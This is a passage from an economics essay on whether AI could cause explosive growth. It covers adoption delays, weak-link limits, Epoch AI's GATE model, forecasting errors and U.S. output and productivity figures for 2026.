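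Redistribution has a less drastic effect. If taxes left the adopters less to reinvest and cut their growth from 30% to 20%, they would reach half of the total after 28 years instead of 19. At 10% growth it would take 61 years, which is too slow to call a takeoff. But taxes can also pay for compensation, which might persuade some refusers to stop blocking the technology.

### When a delay is worth its cost

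The best-known case for slow approval is that of thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. From September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, kept asking for more evidence that it was safe. Doctors later estimated that by the time the drug was withdrawn in Germany in late 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States, where only trial samples had circulated, had 17 known cases.

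Delaying or abandoning a technology can also kill people. In 2000, researchers announced a rice genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, a major cause of childhood blindness. The Philippines did not approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's retreat from nuclear power was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by coal plants that replaced some of the reactors.

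As a rough calculation, if a technology would bring equal benefits every year for fifty years, starting a year late loses 2% of them. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers, by more than two percentage points, the chance of a disaster that would destroy all the benefits. That reduction is not hard to achieve for a technology that might do irreversible harm on a large scale, but it is much harder for an acne cream, whose worst likely effects are redness and peeling. The people who would have been cured during the lost year may also reasonably object to the whole calculation.

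Slower adoption also gives displaced workers time to retrain and regulators time to find mistakes while few people are exposed to them. The extra time helps only if someone uses it. Utah's staged reviews produce evidence each month, but a 180-day pause on building data centres produces none unless somebody studies the water supply or the power grid in the meantime. A limit on data centres could also slow AI companies' own research, which a limit on public use would not do.

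## Combining the limits and checking them against events

A ban, a staged approval and a long course of retraining all slow growth in the same way, by stretching the time an economy needs to collect the gains from a technology. One estimate can therefore cover all of them. If a set of technologies would multiply output by G once people use it fully, and full use takes T years, it adds about

ln(G)/T

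to the yearly growth rate during that time. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so a tenfold gain adds about 7.7% a year if it takes 30 years, 23% if it takes ten and 46% if it takes five. On top of ordinary growth of 3%, a tenfold gain makes growth explosive if it arrives within about eight and a half years.

Halving the adoption time T doubles the added growth. Raising the gain G from tenfold to a hundredfold would have the same effect. But fast adoption adds little growth if the total gain is small. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will raise American output by less than 2% over ten years. That adds at most 0.2% a year, or a single increase of less than 2% if the whole gain came in one year. By comparison, growing 30% a year for a decade requires a G of about 20.

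The formula gives an average, which doesn't show when the growth happens. Suppose each firm produces ten times as much as soon as it adopts, and the share of adopters rises evenly from zero to 100% over ten years. Growth starts at 90% a year and ends at 9%. Now suppose instead that machines take over steps of production at an even pace until only a tenth of the original work is left after ten years. By Amdahl's law, growth then starts at 9% a year and ends at 90%. Both economies end up ten times as large, but halfway through, the first is 5.5 times its original size and the second only 1.8 times.

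### Three cases

Suppose first that production, learning and adoption all need people. Suppose also that machines do nine-tenths of the work and that displaced workers can't learn the remaining jobs. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output can rise to at most 2.7 times its present level. Thirty years is a reasonable guess for T, somewhat less time than factories took to make good use of electric motors.

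If adoption is the only step that needs people, machines can do every job, but firms and households decide when to use them. Binder's estimate of what it would take to give everyone a wealthy American's living standard suggests a G of at least 10. At the current pace, the share of American workers using AI would rise from 10% to 90% in about ten years.

If machines need no human workers, their owners can build a separate economy. With Binder's figures for a machine sector growing 59% a year, total output reaches ten times today's level after about eight years.

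| What still needs people | G | T | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, learning and adoption | 2.7 | 30 years | 3.3% |
| Adoption only | 10 | 10 years | 23% |
| None of these | 10 | 8 years | 29% |

The last two rows look alike for the first decade. After that, the machine sector keeps growing by 59% a year until it reaches a physical limit, while the economy that depended on people adopting the technology has used up its tenfold gain and needs new technologies to grow further.

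Adoption time affects estimated growth the most because its plausible range is so wide. A tenfold gain adds 46% a year to growth if adoption takes five years, but 6% if it takes forty, as it did for electricity. Retraining also matters a lot when production needs people. If displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks, the ceiling rises from 2.7 to 27, and the added growth rises from 3.3% to 11% a year. If adoption also takes ten years instead of thirty, the added growth is 33% a year for a decade, even though people still do a tenth of the tasks.

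These cases treat the technologies as a single batch. Suppose instead that a new batch, worth a doubling of output, arrives every two years and takes ten years to spread. If firms can install five batches at once, growth still builds up to 35% a year, only later. But growth from this source can't exceed 7% a year if firms must finish one batch before starting the next. Slow adoption is therefore a much bigger obstacle when firms can handle only one change at a time.

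### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has built a model that includes several of these frictions. *GATE* (2025) describes the model's three parts. The first turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. The second uses that compute to train AI systems that can do more of the economy's tasks, and to run copies of them as digital workers. The third combines digital workers, people, capital and a fixed resource such as land to produce output. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption and investment, and some of the investment pays for more compute.

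In the model, digital workers can fully replace people in any task that AI can do, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti used for weak links. By default, all displaced workers move at once to the remaining tasks. The only alternative is the opposite extreme, in which they never work again.

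The elasticity and whether workers can change tasks both affect the limit. If AI did 30% of tasks at no cost and all the workers who had done them moved to the other 70%, the combined labour input could rise at most 2.5-fold at GATE's elasticity and 1.7-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. If nobody moved, the limits would be 1.7-fold and 1.2-fold, respectively. GATE's default settings therefore allow far more early growth than the weak-link models do.

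GATE also makes fast construction expensive. To add an amount I of useful capital to a stock K within a year, the planner pays

I + aI²/(2K)

where a is a number of years. If a is 2, enlarging the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than usual for each machine or building, and doubling it in a year costs twice as much. A high enough return makes even that worthwhile, so this friction slows growth without capping it. It is also purely a cost of building. Nothing in the formula represents a hospital that distrusts the software or a town that votes against a data centre.

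Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3%, or 6–60% a year, with the gains arriving over roughly a decade. In the default run, growth can pass 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth, all at once: developers capture less of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never change jobs. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks and became explosive around full automation.

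The default run also has world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Including investors' doubts and poorly rewarded research in the model lowers the recommended share of world output from 24% to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause of the gap. Slow adoption is a plausible candidate, since investors who expect to wait ten years for customers have less reason to build now.

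The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the GATE model, Benzell argues that physical work couldn't change that soon even if AGI arrived the next day. To reach 20% growth, AI would have to take over essentially all the work that people can do remotely, perhaps a quarter of the total. They also object that GATE uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks, even though the few tasks that nothing can replace would cause most of the delay. The model treats all physical capital alike, although full automation would need very different equipment, and it has no setting for regulation.

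Some criticisms suggest that GATE may instead understate the speed of a takeoff. It holds all technology outside AI constant, so its digital workers never invent a better engine or drug. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI and mostly praised it, doubts that one fixed number can describe how people and AI work together, since AI that helps experienced staff today might later manage or replace them.

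GATE helps show how much weak links and construction costs slow growth when adoption is immediate. Because it assumes immediate adoption, it can't show that this will happen. If every firm began using each new ability ten years after AI acquired it, the growth path would shift at least ten years later, and further if the wait discouraged investment. The model also isn't independent support for the earlier explosive-growth arguments, since Erdil and Besiroglu helped write it.

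### What forecasters got right and wrong

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
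|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
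| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

Todd's test-score forecasts were more optimistic than most and still far too low. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

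The revenue forecasts were also too low, but by much less. Todd's own figure of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters were right about the wider economy. The scoring is informal and covers Todd's own predictions, but the capability errors are too large for that to matter much.

These results are consistent. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is about a thousandth of it. If AI companies doubled their revenue and the whole increase were new output, world growth would rise by 0.1 percentage points. Revenue leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, but those gains would have to be enormous to show up in world growth yet.

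### Output and productivity in late 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September 2026, the fastest in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The government's first estimate was 3.4%. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), new data on software prices account for much of the revision, and the next estimate, on 23 December, may change the figure again.

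A single quarter's growth is a poor guide. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) puts U.S. growth at only 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025, and *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (Financial Express, 2026) puts it at 2.5% and 2.2% for the next two quarters. Over the whole year, the U.S. economy grew by about 2.3%. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, or a little over 2% per person.

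American productivity, measured as output per hour in nonfarm businesses, rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI may have helped, but that period began three years before ChatGPT's release. Growth also slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), while more workers were using AI.

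Economists mostly credit AI with raising investment. In the first estimate of U.S. growth for the third quarter, spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and on software at 9.6%, while housing investment fell (*US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Boston 25 News, 2026). Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics said growth reflected a "rampant AI boom" along with strength elsewhere (*U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3*, RTTNews, 2026). He expects growth to depend increasingly on capital spending.

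Building data centres raises output whether or not the AI inside them proves useful. Part of the spending adds nothing to measured output, because statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import. Consumer spending, which is more than two-thirds of the economy, grew at a 4.2% rate, helped by rich households whose shares had risen in value.

The effect of using AI is harder to see. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) says that AI spending probably drove a jump in productivity in 2025, but also that trade and immigration policies held back hiring. American employers added 584,000 jobs that year, down from 2 million in 2024. A firm that is reluctant to hire may get more output from each worker for a while without any new technology.

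Surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming imply that AI saved about 1.6% of American work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in spring 2026. If workers put all of that time into extra output, AI use has been adding roughly 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At that pace, workers would need about seventy years to reach the 35% gain available from using such tools in every hour of work. The true contribution would be smaller if workers spend the saved time on something else, though it could be larger because of agents that work without people.

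### Telling a cap from a delay

AI has progressed quickly while the economy has grown at its ordinary rate. This is equally consistent with a lasting cap on growth, set by tasks that only people can do, and with a delay. AI may still be too small a part of the economy to raise growth much, or firms may have automated only the first few steps of their work, which by Amdahl's law yields small gains because the remaining steps take as long as before.

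Suppose AI companies and the businesses that run on their systems produce 0.1% of world output and double it every year. They would add less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth now, about 2 points after five years and 35 after ten. A forecaster who looked only at total output would see almost no change in growth for several years.

More detailed measurements could distinguish between the two sooner. The most direct is how much time AI saves each user as the systems improve. So far it has stayed at about 5.6% of working time for weekly users, despite large gains in what AI can do. If it stays flat through several more generations of AI, a cap becomes more likely, unless new users who save less time are lowering the average and masking gains among experienced users.

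Researchers could also measure how long firms take to adopt each new AI ability, from when AI first does a task reliably and cheaply to when half of the relevant firms use it. If that time falls from ten years to five and then to two, the delay caused by people is shrinking. If it stays at ten years, researchers would need to find out whether firms can adopt several new abilities at once.

Labour's share of income is another clue, because it eventually rises under a weak-link cap. The Tribune reports that this share was 53.0% in American business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. If such a cap were already tight, the share would be growing. The low share is weak evidence against a future cap, because labour's share can fall while machines take over the easier tasks and then rise once only the hardest are left. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI,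 such as higher profit margins.

The clearest evidence would come from businesses with hardly any human steps. If automated factories or AI-run firms kept growing by 50% a year after becoming large, people in the rest of the economy would only be delaying the takeoff. If those businesses stalled for lack of something only people could supply, that missing input would be a real limit.

### The case for slower growth

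The writer Magnus Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* and a companion essay that the growth rate of the world economy may already have peaked. World output grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s. Output has since doubled three times, but its growth rate has fallen to about 3%. Over most of earlier history, three doublings of output brought faster growth. Vinding thinks the chance that growth has peaked for good is too high to ignore, though he doesn't claim that it probably has.

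The latest growth figures fit this view. The world economy is still growing about 3% a year, and the American economy's 2.3% growth over the past year is typical. Faster productivity growth since 2019 counts slightly against it, but even at 2.2% a year, output per hour would take over thirty years to double.

Roughly two-fifths of the decline in world economic growth, though, comes from population growth slowing from about 2.1% a year in the 1960s to 0.83% now, and machine workers could make up for that. The rest, a decline in growth per person, is better evidence for Vinding.

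The argument from computing has held up badly. Vinding points out that the world's fastest supercomputers fell behind their old trend after about 2013. Vinding also wrote that growth in the computing power behind the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped after 2018. But O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) find in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024.

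Vinding also relies on the fact that most economists don't expect an explosion. Their forecasts of total output have been good so far. But O'Neill and colleagues note that the low forecasts of AI's effect cover only recent systems such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI. Even a sound forecast of GPT-4's economic effect may therefore be of little use in predicting the effect of machines that can do every job.

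A better argument is that the feedback already present in chip design has not caused a runaway. Intel has long used computers to design faster chips, which make better computers for designing the next chips. Vinding expects that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy. This argument is persuasive against a takeoff within days but weaker against one over several years, because people still did much of Intel's work, and an automated economy could build more chip factories and power stations.

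Some technologies also have little room left to improve. Electric motors are already about 90% efficient, so a perfect one would do only 11% more work with the same electricity. But an economy can also grow by building more motors, and then the limit is energy. Vinding cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, in less than 350 years solar panels would have to cover all the land on Earth. Energy use would by then be about 3,000 times today's level. At a continuous growth rate of 30% a year, it would reach that level in about 27 years.
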